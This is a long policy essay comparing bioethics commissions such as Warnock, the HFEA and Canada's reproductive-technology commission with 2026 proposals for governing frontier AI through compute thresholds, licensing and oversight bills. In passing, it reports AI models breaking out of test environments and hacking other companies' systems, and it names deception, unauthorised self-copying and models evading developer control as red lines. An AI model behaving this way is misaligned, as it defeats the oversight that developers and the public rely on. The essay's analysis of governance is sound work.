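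| Body | Legal basis | Who can end it | Lay members | Technical facts from | Duty to respond | Power to forbid | Funding | Openness | Form of rule | Route for revision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnock committee | Ministers' decision | Ministers | 9 of 16 | Own members, officials, witnesses | None | None | Government | Report and dissents, but not evidence | Number of days | Parliament | Basis of the 1990 Act |
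| HFEA | Act of Parliament | Parliament | Over half | Inspectors, compulsory data | — | Yes, by licence | Mostly fees | Minutes | Statutory bans, case decisions | Parliament | No lawful embryo research without a licence |
| Nuffield Council | Private foundation | Funders | 10 of 15 on embryo review | Own specialists, published research | None | None | Two charities, one public funder | Reports, register of interests | Number of days, project limits | Parliament | Embryo limit unchanged so far |
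| US National Commission | Act of Congress | Congress | 6 of 11 | Own members and staff | Yes, with deadlines | None | Federal | Published recommendations | Principles, then regulations | Health department | Federal research rules |
| Ethics Advisory Board | Department rules | Health department | Mixed | Own members | None | No IVF grant without its review | Federal | Report | Number of days | Health department | Its closure blocked IVF grants |
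| President's Commission | Act of Congress | Congress | Mixed | Own members and staff | Yes, all agencies | None | Federal | Reports | Model law, guidance | States, courts, agencies | State laws defining death |
| Kass council | President's order | President | Mixed | Own members | None | None | Federal | Rival arguments | Proposed moratorium | Congress | No cloning law |
| French council (CCNE) | Decree, later statute | Parliament | About two-thirds | Own members, hearings | None | None | State | National debates | Statute | Scheduled review | Prepared bioethics laws |
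| German Ethics Council | Statute | Bundestag | Mixed | Own members | None | None | State | Opinions with dissents | Options for a statute | Bundestag | Informed embryo-testing law |
| Google's council | Company decision | Google | About half | Google | None | None | Google | Planned report | — | — | None |
| Axon's board | Company decision | Axon | Mixed | Axon's products and data | None in law | None | Axon | Reports, some secrecy | Company promises | Axon | Some products withheld |
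| UK data ethics centre | Ministers' decision | Ministers | Mixed | Own staff | Promise only | None | Government | Reviews | Recommendations | Ministers | Disclosure of official algorithms |
| EU expert group | Commission decision | Commission | Nearly half from industry | Own members | None | None | Commission | Guidelines | General requirements | EU legislators | Some duties in the AI Act |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Company rules, state agreements | OpenAI, within those agreements | Specialist chair | Company staff | — | Can halt a release | OpenAI's foundation | Little | Case decisions | OpenAI, within those agreements | No known halt |
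| Anthropic's Trust | Company charter | Shareholder supermajority | 4 of 4 | Company | — | Only through directors | — | Key agreements unpublished | — | Shareholders | No known constraint |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Contract and trust | Meta, by not adding funds | Most | Meta, users, public comments | Promise only | Yes, for single posts | Irrevocable trust | Published rulings | Case decisions | Meta | Posts removed or restored |

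### Similar members, different power

The American Ethics Advisory Board and the British Warnock committee are the most similar pair. Both mixed specialists with lay people and recommended a 14-day limit on embryo research. Parliament made the Warnock committee's proposals law, but the American health department closed its board the year after it reported. Because the two reached nearly the same answer, the quality of their moral reasoning can't explain why only one shaped the law.

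Britain's data ethics centre also had a varied board but had no basis in statute, so ministers could dissolve it far more easily than they could dissolve the HFEA. A varied membership helps a body's decisions win acceptance but doesn't oblige anyone to carry them out.

### Similar power, different standing

Neither Google's council nor Axon's board could forbid anything. Google's employees rejected the council before it met, while Axon's board members published their reasoning and persuaded the company to withhold products.

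Legal power can fail just as fast when the people subject to it don't accept it. OpenAI's directors were entitled to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but staff forced his reinstatement by threatening to leave for Microsoft. An embryologist who dislikes an HFEA decision can't escape it by changing employers, because the Act covers every laboratory in the country. The HFEA also applies rules that Parliament made before a dispute began, and it gives applicants reasons for its decisions and a right of appeal.

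### What the successes had in common

The clearest lasting successes are British embryo law, the American rules for research on people, the French bioethics laws and parts of the EU's AI Act. In each case, someone with legal authority turned advice into a rule, and a separate body enforced it. Advice can't bind anyone until someone gives it force, so this pattern is close to true by definition. The authorities' reasons for acting are more informative.

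Governments that acted on a commission's advice were usually under pressure to settle the question. American scientists could not get federal money for most research on living fetuses until the National Commission had reported. British MPs had come close to banning embryo research, the French Parliament had a review scheduled, and the European Commission's president had promised a law. American officials faced no similar pressure to act on compensation for injured research subjects.

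In all four successes, the advisory body also published its reasons and made proposals specific enough for officials to draft a rule from them. Other features appear in only some of the cases. The EU group had no clear lay majority, only the National Commission's proposals legally required a response, and only France has a timetable for revision. Bright-line rules helped in Britain, but the Belmont principles were general and needed local boards to apply them.

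Most of the bodies that failed had no protection from people who disliked their advice. Google, Axon and British ministers could get rid of their advisers or bypass them, and President Bush could replace members of the Kass council. But a statute was not enough to save the ethics committee that Congress created in 1985.

### Canada as a test

In October 1989 the Canadian government appointed the Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies, whose published mandate closely resembled Warnock's. It covered "current and potential" scientific developments, their social, ethical and legal implications, and the policies and safeguards that should apply. The members came from medicine, law, religion and sociology, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *New Reproductive Technologies, Royal Commission on*. The chair, Patricia Baird, was a medical geneticist, whereas British ministers had chosen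 a philosopher for that role.

*The Politics of “Choice”* (Daley, 2011) describes how the commission broke down. Four members asked for information about its research plans, budget and contracts, and for meetings without staff, which Baird refused. They boycotted commission meetings, leaving too few members for a quorum, so Prime Minister Brian Mulroney appointed two more. On 6 December 1991 the four sued Baird and the government, and ten days later the government dismissed them.

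The commission was also unusually secretive. Staff had to sign agreements that barred them from discussing even trivial office matters. A federation representing more than 15,000 social scientists asked how the commission awarded contracts and reviewed research, but did not get the information. The National Action Committee on the Status of Women, which had campaigned for the inquiry, urged its member groups to boycott it. Warnock's committee had also been divided and kept its evidence private, but its dissenters stayed until the end.

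Baird's remaining commissioners reported in November 1993 with 293 recommendations, including criminal bans and a national licensing body. In 1995 the health minister announced a voluntary moratorium on practices such as human cloning and paying surrogate mothers. A bill followed in 1996 but lapsed when an election was called in 1997. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-56* notes that the 1996 bill had no clear mechanism for regulating the activities it did not prohibit. Parliament passed the Assisted Human Reproduction Act in March 2004, more than ten years after the report, compared with six years in Britain.

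The new regulator hardly regulated anything. Baylis (2012) recounts in *The Demise of Assisted Human Reproduction Canada* that the board first met in March 2007, three years after the Act. Experts had shortlisted 25 candidates, but ministers appointed only two of them and included no patient representative. Health Canada, the federal health department, introduced one of the 30 regulations that the Act anticipated. Without the others, the agency could not run a licensing system, and it never licensed a clinic. Clinics continued their existing activities, which the Act allowed without a licence until a date set by the government. Baylis, a philosopher, sat on the board until resigning in 2010. Another member left at the same time, and four senior staff had left the year before, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Two quit board of Canadian fertility watchdog*.

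Quebec had meanwhile challenged much of the Act. Canada's constitution gives criminal law to the federal Parliament but leaves most health care to the provinces. Quebec accepted the bans on cloning and on paying surrogates as criminal law, but argued that most of the rest regulated medicine. In *Reference re Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2010), four judges of the Supreme Court of Canada would have upheld the whole scheme because it protected morality, health and safety. But the Court split 4-4-1 and struck down the core of the federal licensing system (University of Toronto Faculty of Law, 2011). The bans that Quebec had accepted included a 14-day limit on embryo culture, so Canada kept that bright-line rule, but the federal government lost the power to license research within it.

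The government announced in its March 2012 budget that it would close the agency, which was costing $10.5 million a year. Baylis and Downie, in *The tale of Assisted Human Reproduction Canada*, partly blame the ruling, but also "a series of squandered opportunities". The timing supports their view, since the agency had existed for almost five years before the court ruled, and 18 months after the ruling Health Canada was still not writing new regulations, even for the powers that had survived.

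Baird's commission had warned that letting jurisdictional arrangements delay or fragment the country's response would be "a mistake of enormous proportions" (Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies). Its internal conflict lost it allies who might have pressed ministers to act sooner. But Parliament adopted the main parts of its plan, so the missing regulations explain the regulator's failure better than the conflict does.

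Canada therefore had a public report, a statute and a licensing body, and still got little constraint beyond the criminal bans, which the police rarely enforced. This suggests that it also matters what happens when officials do nothing. Canadian clinics could continue, so delay suited them, whereas British researchers could not work without a licence and so needed a working HFEA. American scientists waiting for fetal research money also needed officials to act. The Ethics Advisory Board shows the danger of this arrangement, since its absence blocked federal grants for IVF research.

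### Other explanations for the British success

British IVF was a small field in the 1980s, which probably made voluntary licensing easier to arrange. But this does not explain why the system lasted after IVF became a common treatment.

Scientists' desire for legal certainty explains more, since they accepted inspection in return for protection from a ban. But doctors had not always welcomed outsiders. Chadwick and Wilson (2018), in *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK*, recall that the physician Maurice Pappworth asked in 1967 for a law requiring committees, each with at least one outside member, to review medical research. Ministers replied that ethics was a matter for the profession. When the lawyer Ian Kennedy made similar demands in 1980, senior doctors took them seriously, partly because Margaret Thatcher's government wanted all the professions to face outside scrutiny.

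The 14-day limit also had no effect on scientists' work when Parliament set it. This helps explain why they accepted the limit, but not why they accepted licences and inspections, which affected their work immediately. Canada's 14-day limit had no effect on research in 2004 either, but the licensing system around it still failed.

Embryo research was an exception to the British norm that a government with a majority can pass what it likes. In April 1990 the health secretary told MPs that the main parties regarded it as a matter of individual conscience (Hansard (1990)). The government's control of the timetable helped, but it did not get the votes through party discipline. Canada had majority governments for the whole period between Baird's report and the 2004 Act, yet took longer to legislate. Britain's lack of provinces with a constitutional claim to regulate medicine probably mattered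 more than its government's majority.

Mulkay (1997), in *Embryo research and the slippery slope*, attributes the scientists' victory to many factors and thinks they won over a substantial number of firm opponents. If so, persuasion had more effect than the vote totals alone show. These explanations are compatible, and several help explain why Parliament and the scientists were willing to accept Warnock's institutions.

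### Do commissions manufacture consent?

Some scholars think bioethics commissions exist mainly to make research acceptable to the public. According to the Times Higher Education review, Mulkay found that supporters of embryo research portrayed their moral critics as irrational people whose fears came from science fiction. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how states govern science, argues in *Designs on Nature* (2005) that official ethics bodies can turn political disputes into questions for a new kind of expert. On this view, once a dispute moves to a committee, citizens who simply object to the research have little influence.

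According to Duncan Wilson's history, written with the bioethicist Ruth Chadwick, each side gained from bioethics. Its advocates told doctors that outsiders would "reduce the burden of responsibility" and assured the public that no horrors were going on in laboratories. Medical journals that had dismissed bioethics as an American trend came to see it as vital to scientific progress. In Singapore, the state promoted bioethics in the 1990s partly to reassure foreign companies that the country was a safe place to invest in biomedicine.

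*Bioethics as a Governance Practice* (Montgomery, 2016) summarises a related argument by the sociologist John Evans about the United States. Government officials could decide who counted as an authority on ethics. They wanted a set of abstract principles that seemed neutral between moral traditions, and bioethicists gained influence by supplying one. Theologians, whose answers depended on a particular faith, lost influence. If Evans is right, officials helped select the kind of moral reasoning they would later receive as independent advice.

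Warnock's own words partly support the critics. She wanted a national ethics commission partly to counter hostility to science, so that researchers could "continue, as we must, to push back the frontiers of science". In *Ethereal Ethics* (2004), the embryologist Robin Lovell-Badge praised British ethicists for their independence. He also observed that they generally supported embryo research, which may have made their independence easier for scientists like him to admire.

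Montgomery, who has chaired the Nuffield Council and so has a stake in the answer, replies that no position is neutral, because leaving the law alone is also a decision and needs as much justification as changing it. Someone has to decide before everyone agrees, and a good system divides that work. Parliament sets the main limits, the HFEA applies them, clinicians decide about individual patients, and opponents can still go to court or campaign for a new law. Montgomery thinks a system that prevented all such dispute would soon lose its legitimacy.

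He also thinks it is legitimate to keep people who oppose embryo research on principle off the HFEA's licensing committee, since its job is to apply the Act. That is fair for a licensing body, but it would be a bad rule for a commission still deciding whether to permit the research. Warnock's committee was more credible because it included three members who rejected all embryo research.

If commissions do manufacture consent, the British one did so imperfectly. *How useful is the concept of the ‘harm threshold’ in reproductive ethics* points out that the 1990 Act met with controversies and legal challenges, and that people on many sides rejected the values behind it. A body can also both legitimise research and restrict it, which was roughly the bargain scientists made. The important question is whether it can refuse scientists something they want. British law has done so since 2016, but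 critics can fairly reply that the Nuffield Council now wants a longer limit on embryo research.

### How much so few cases can prove

The table has only sixteen rows for ten institutional features, so many different theories would fit it. The rows are also not independent, because the Warnock committee, the HFEA and the Nuffield Council all worked on the same British law. Most of these bodies are well known because they succeeded or collapsed, and a sample that included forgotten committees might look different. Governments also tend to give statutes and secure funding to bodies they already intend to listen to, so a statute may reflect political will as much as it creates influence.

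A few cases are enough to refute a general rule about which features are needed or sufficient. Canada shows that a statute and a licensing body do not guarantee that moral deliberation will be binding. The EU group influenced a law even though it had no clear lay majority, and New York's task force did so even though no one was required to respond to its recommendations.

Claims about what caused a success are weaker, and the best evidence for them comes from changes within a single case. The American health department's duty to respond worked much better before the National Commission closed than afterwards. The law and the department stayed the same, so the commission's presence probably made the difference. The argument about what happens when officials do nothing is plausible, but a fifth case could easily overturn it, because it rests on four cases and abortion politics or federalism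 complicates at least two of them.

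## What could carry over to frontier AI

Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, argues for learning from Warnock in her book *AI Needs You* (2024). She uses IVF, the 1967 treaty on outer space and the early governance of the internet as examples of politics shaping a powerful new technology. On her account, a committee of varied people found a limit that most of the public could accept, and British science then prospered because researchers knew what was allowed. She is broadly right about the effects of the 1990 Act, although the committee's report was not enough on its own to win the votes for the Act.

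### The request for an AI commission

Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative peer, drew the same lesson. According to Hansard, on 8 January 2026 she acknowledged the fear that regulation would drive technologists abroad, but answered that Britain had already dealt with a global technology that was both very promising and frightening. She wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to work out what AI should do, instead of waiting to find out what it could do.

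Two peers backed her in a debate on superintelligence on 29 January (Hansard, 2026). Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, argued that Warnock had answered the moral question before the technology arrived, and that her framework had become a competitive advantage for British research. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, thought a moratorium on superintelligence would be unenforceable and supported a commission instead. He suggested that it consult Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, all AI researchers or heads of AI companies. They would be useful witnesses, but Warnock's committee also heard from churches, lawyers and anti-abortion groups. The following week, a peer asked for "a commission or working group of experts" on the pace of progress (Hansard, 2026). Such a group would conduct a technical inquiry and have no special standing to say what the law should permit.

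Ministers did not take up the idea. Lord Leong replied on 8 January that AI was a general-purpose technology, so existing regulators in fields such as medicine and finance should regulate most of it at the point of use. When Lord Clement-Jones asked whether this gave developers a free pass, Leong said the government was still working out at which level to regulate, according to Hansard. In February a minister pointed to the AI Security Institute's tests against "clear red lines", which included deception and a model copying itself without permission. But the institute can't stop a company from releasing a model that crosses one of these lines.

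Harding tried again after the 2026 King's Speech, the government's annual list of planned laws, left out an AI bill. She asked for a commission, then a Green Paper to consult on a law and a White Paper to set out the government's plans. The minister defended regulation at the point of use and did not mention a commission (Hansard). In July, ministers' position was that they would act if they found gaps in the law (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

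None of these replies was an argument against a commission. The proposal to regulate AI at the point of use is a view about who should regulate it, and a commission could have examined that view.

### The Manchester Compact

The government's tone changed on 30 November, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

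- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The core principle is that humans must always retain control of AI systems. This at least addresses what developers should be allowed to build, a question ministers had avoided since January. It is not yet a bright-line rule, because control comes in degrees and two honest inspectors could disagree about whether a company had lost it.

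The AI Security Institute will propose detailed standards before the next G20 meeting. The announced plan has no role for a lay commission, so technical staff will be the first to try to draw the line. They may do it well, but people who distrust both the government and the companies will have little reason to accept the result.

Britain legislated first on embryo research, and other countries copied it. Burnham also reversed that order for AI, indicating that international principles should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order makes sense because most frontier developers are not in Britain, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the United States and China to join. But Britain has no limits of its own while it waits for them, and The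 Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Burnham himself conceded the world couldn't wait for the November 2027 summit.

### Is there an AI equivalent of fourteen days?

The 14-day rule had four useful properties: an inspector could observe whether an embryo was in culture, the inspector could count the days, Parliament set the limit before anyone could reach it, and a researcher who broke it could go to prison. None of the three limits most often proposed for AI has all four.

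**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Companies know roughly how many they have used, and an inspector could check their figure against data centre records. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier developers uses a threshold of 10^26. Both thresholds trigger duties such as risk assessment rather than prohibitions.

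Developers would soon reach a compute limit set above the level of current training runs. The 14-day limit was about twice what any laboratory could reach in 1984, and scientists did not get close to it until 2016. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, developers would reach a limit of twice the current record in about six months.

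Compute also lacks anything like the primitive streak. Nobody has found a comparable event at 10^26 operations, so a threshold set there would need some other moral justification.

**Dangerous capabilities**, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, are much closer to what people fear. Testers can observe them only in part, because a successful test shows that a model can do something, but a failed one may mean only that the testers did not find the right method. It is also late to set some of these limits before models reach them. By mid-2026 Anthropic had already limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners because of its hacking abilities.

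Legislators could instead base the limit on how much harm a model might cause. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting, Anthropic has pitched a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. An inspector enforcing the fourteen-day rule can count the days an embryo has been in a dish, but officials applying these thresholds would have to forecast harm, and a company could always dispute their estimate.

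**AI improving itself without human direction** is the candidate most like the primitive streak, because it marks a morally important change. Until that happens, somebody decides what the next model will be like and can be held responsible for it. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the directors of the AI Security Institute warned Burnham in November that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. A limit set at this point would still be slightly ahead of current practice. In September, OpenAI valued its research agents' work at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding their shares.

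Human direction of AI research fades gradually, as an embryo develops gradually, which makes it hard to draw a legal line. A company may let AI propose experiments, then run them, then choose which results to build on, while people still approve the budget. Warnock used a biological event to justify the limit on embryo research, but defined the limit as a number of days. A similar approach might work for AI. A law could forbid any training run above a stated size unless a named person had approved its design in writing, and require the company to keep a record that an inspector could check. But a person can approve a design without understanding it, so the rule would keep a human in the process without guaranteeing that they were in control.

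| Candidate limit | Observable | Countable | Ahead of practice | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from company and data centre records | Yes | Only briefly | Yes, while training needs large data centres |
| Dangerous capabilities | Partly, by testing | Test scores only | Not for hacking | Only with access to unreleased models |
| Forecast deaths or damage | No | Only as an estimate | Yes | Only if officials can prove the forecast |
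| Self-improvement without human direction | Partly, from inside the company | Human approvals could be counted | Just | Only with inspectors or reliable records |

### How a compute limit decays

Another problem with a fixed compute limit is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If a given capability takes C operations today and training becomes g times more efficient each year, the same capability will take C/g^t operations after t years. For example, if C is 10^26 and g is 3, it will take 10^26 divided by 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, operations after three years.

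Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. That makes g about 2.8, and the figure after three years about 4.4 × 10^24. Their range was wide, from five to 14 months:

| Halving time | g | Compute after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
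| 5 months | 5.3 | 6.8 × 10^23 |

The estimate covers models released up to 2023, before AI did much of the companies' research, so efficiency may well be improving faster now. Even at the central figure, a capability that needed 10^26 operations would drop below the EU's 10^25 threshold in a little over two years. The 14-day limit on embryo research does not have this problem, because an embryo on day 14 is at the same stage in 2026 as it was in 1984.

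A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold each year. Under the central estimate, it would have to cut the threshold by almost two-thirds annually to keep covering the same capability. Each cut would bring in smaller companies and university laboratories that could never have afforded the original training run, and eventually the rule would cover too many people to inspect. A compute threshold is therefore useful for deciding which developers need watching this year, but it would work poorly as a permanent moral limit.

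### Licences, European powers and American bills

An embryo researcher needs the HFEA's approval before starting work, but the EU's AI Act lets a developer release a model without permission, so the model stays on sale if European officials are slow or undecided. A developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test the model, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since 2 August 2026 it has also had a power the HFEA would like, to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

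*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three American bills that would go further in different ways. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Scheme | Status in early December 2026 | Who examines the work | Control over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| British embryo licence | In force | HFEA inspectors | No work without permission |
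| EU AI Act | In force | European Commission | Release allowed; model can be restricted or recalled |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Federal standards; release can be blocked |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed, revised since July | Independent organisations | No binding federal standards; dangerous models can be blocked |

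Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to the British system, because a company could not release an advanced model without approval. Official delays would therefore hurt the company, as they would have hurt British embryo researchers but not Canadian clinics.

A licence for release may still come too late. The HFEA controls the creation and keeping of embryos in the laboratory, including those that will never be transferred to a womb. Some of the most worrying AI incidents have happened before release. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, complained that companies' models had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Under the draft, evaluators would test models before even internal use.

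The SAFE AI draft also addresses self-improvement directly. A federal testing body could require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". These powers could in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues call the draft the strongest of the three but criticise its timing, since most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately.

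An embryo researcher has to justify a project to get a licence, but Anthropic's draft would put the burden of proof on the government, which would have to show that a model was likely to cause a catastrophe. The draft would also override some state laws.

None of the American bills would settle who should decide how much risk from a model is acceptable in return for its benefits. Evaluators can estimate how likely a model is to help someone attack a power station, but whether that risk is acceptable is a moral judgment. Putting the regulator inside the Commerce Department would leave that judgment to an agency under a secretary whose job is to promote American business. Congress could instead give it to a committee with a lay majority, as Britain's Parliament did for decisions about embryos, and leave the testing to the evaluators.

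### Where lay members would get their facts

Warnock's committee learned its embryology from Anne McLaren, who worked for the publicly funded Medical Research Council. An AI commission would find it harder to recruit someone like her, because many of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them. In September 2026 a coalition of campaign groups told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what these models could do. Their letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), called for mandatory, independent audits.

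Legislators could get facts from several sources. Government evaluators inside the companies would have the most access and be the most independent, provided they did not expect the companies to hire them later. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) supports a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the results.

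Oversight doesn't have to be compromised when companies pay for it. British clinics supply most of the HFEA's income, but they can't choose their inspector or replace one who finds fault. If an AI company could choose its evaluator each year, an evaluator that wanted to be rehired would have a reason to be lenient, even if nothing in the contract required it. A regulator could avoid this by collecting the fees itself and assigning the evaluators.

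Britain already has the technical half of such a system in the AI Security Institute. The institute had tested more than 30 models by early 2026, but it depends on companies' consent. Tarassenko proposed a bill to make it an independent statutory body, because a future government could otherwise repurpose it or shut it down overnight. The history of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation suggests this worry is realistic. The bill would also have required the institute to advise ministers and Parliament, but it did not win a place in the ballot for debating time.

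Even with independent testers, lay members would face a problem that Warnock's lay members did not. Embryologists in 1983 disagreed about where to draw the line, but they agreed on what happens in the first two weeks. AI researchers disagree about whether superintelligence is near, and the AI Security Institute said it was "highly uncertain" when it warned that capabilities could outrun control. A commission could deal with this by making its limits conditional. It might decide now what must be true before anyone lets AI direct its own development, without predicting when that will become possible.

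### Replies and review dates

A duty to respond is the easiest feature to copy, and British governments already accept a version of it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for AI legislation on 14 September 2026, and by convention ministers had two months to reply. They replied on 20 November, six days late, and emphasised the role of existing regulators. The committee did not get a bill, and a duty to respond cannot guarantee one.

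The duty to respond might achieve more if it applied to companies. A commission could recommend, for instance, that developers stop letting AI approve its own safety tests, and each developer would have to comply or publish its reasons for refusing. Competitors' answers would be easy to compare. Deadlines would have to be short. The American law of 1974 allowed up to 240 days between a recommendation and a decision, and an AI company may release several models in that time.

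Scheduled revision needs more adaptation. A seven-year cycle like the French one is too slow, but revising every limit annually would leave no limit settled. One answer is to separate the moral rule from the measurements used to apply it. Parliament could require by law that a person direct the development of new models, and let a regulator update the size of training run that needs written approval. The EU has done something like this with its compute threshold, which the Commission can change without a new Act.

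Giving a regulator this power exposes it to lobbying, since companies will always have an argument for a looser limit. The law could let the regulator tighten the limit on its own but require a vote of Parliament to loosen it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics proposed a similar division of power between Parliament and the HFEA.

### Speed and foreign rivals

Eight years passed in Britain between Warnock's appointment and the 1990 Act, and an AI commission on that timetable would report on technology that no longer mattered. Harding's plan for a commission, a Green Paper and a White Paper would be hard to finish in under two or three years. In the same speech she warned that doing nothing was "really dangerous", but she did not explain what should happen while that process ran.

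Commissions can be faster than this. The American National Commission reported on fetal research within months, and most of the British delay came after the Warnock committee had finished. A commission that was asked only whether AI may direct its own development could probably report within six months. A temporary limit until then, like the one on fetal research, would help, but governments would have to be willing to impose it.

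Foreign competition is a more serious objection. Lord Markham, a Conservative, told the Lords in January that he feared a one-sided moratorium because North Korea or al-Qaeda might build superintelligence first. Supporters of the Warnock model reply that Britain did not wait for other countries in 1990 and that its scientists benefited. But embryo research is a weak comparison here. A foreign laboratory that keeps an embryo for 20 days makes nobody in Britain less safe, whereas a dangerous AI system built abroad could attack British hospitals. Even a justified national limit on AI can therefore fail to protect the people who adopted it.

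This is a strong argument for seeking an international agreement, but a weaker one against having any national rule. Markham's examples also depend on superintelligence being cheap to build and easy to hide. Frontier training currently takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, although Markham's point will gradually get stronger as it takes less compute to reach a given capability. It is also unclear whether Britain would be acting alone. Baroness Neville-Jones predicted in the same debate that the United States would not regulate AI while Donald Trump was president, but by December Hashim and colleagues described the MONITOR Act's approval system as in effect a formal version of what his administration was already doing.

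### Secrets and copies

An AI commission would have to keep some of its evidence secret, which would make it harder for the commission to earn moral authority. AI companies guard their methods from competitors, and some of their findings would be dangerous if misused. A detailed account of how a model designed a pathogen might help someone commit a crime, whereas an embryology committee can publish its evidence without that risk.

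The HFEA partly reconciles confidentiality with openness, because its inspectors see confidential records and its committee publishes minutes with reasons. An AI regulator could publish its decision, the limit it applied and the general nature of the risk, and let security-cleared lay members read the rest. This would be less open than embryo licensing but far more open than DeepMind's ethics board was.

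Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and alter a copy. A regulator can stop work on embryos by closing the laboratory, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have saved, so the EU's power to withdraw a model would achieve little once the weights were public. Licensing could still work if the regulator decided before publication, since a developer releases a model's weights only once. But Britain could not license a foreign developer that had no business in the country, and users could remove whatever safeguards the original model had.

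### A technology with many uses

The ministers' main argument was that AI has uses in every part of the economy, which is a good reason not to have a single regulator for all of them. The risks of a program that reads X-rays have little in common with those of one that marks essays, and a medical regulator knows more about hospitals than an AI regulator would.

The argument is much weaker against a limit on development. A model escaping its developer's control is not a problem specific to any sector, and no existing British regulator is responsible for preventing it. There are also few frontier developers to supervise, and in this respect frontier AI resembles British IVF in the 1980s. The original FRONTIER Act, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), was aimed mainly at the largest developers. The HFEA has never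 tried to regulate all of medicine, and an AI licensing body could likewise leave ordinary uses to other regulators.

### Medicine's shared aims

The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that AI lacks most of what makes medical ethics work. Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and owe them duties that can override an employer's interests. They also have a long professional tradition, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and professional bodies that can bar them from practising. AI developers mostly work for companies with duties to shareholders. They have no common aim comparable to health, and nobody can bar them from the work for unethical conduct.

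Mittelstadt's account explains much about the AI ethics bodies of 2018 and 2019, which relied on developers' goodwill. It also identifies an advantage that embryo research had over AI. Established medical bodies could set up voluntary licensing themselves, and doctors who ignored it risked their colleagues' disapproval. AI has no profession with comparable authority.

But British embryo law relied on criminal penalties and licences rather than medical duties. An embryo researcher has no patient whose health is the aim of the work, and people disagreed about whether an embryo was someone who could be wronged. The lack of shared professional aims in AI development is therefore a reason to expect less from AI principles and to rely more on enforceable law. Mittelstadt drew a similar conclusion and suggested treating the development of high-risk AI as a licensed profession.
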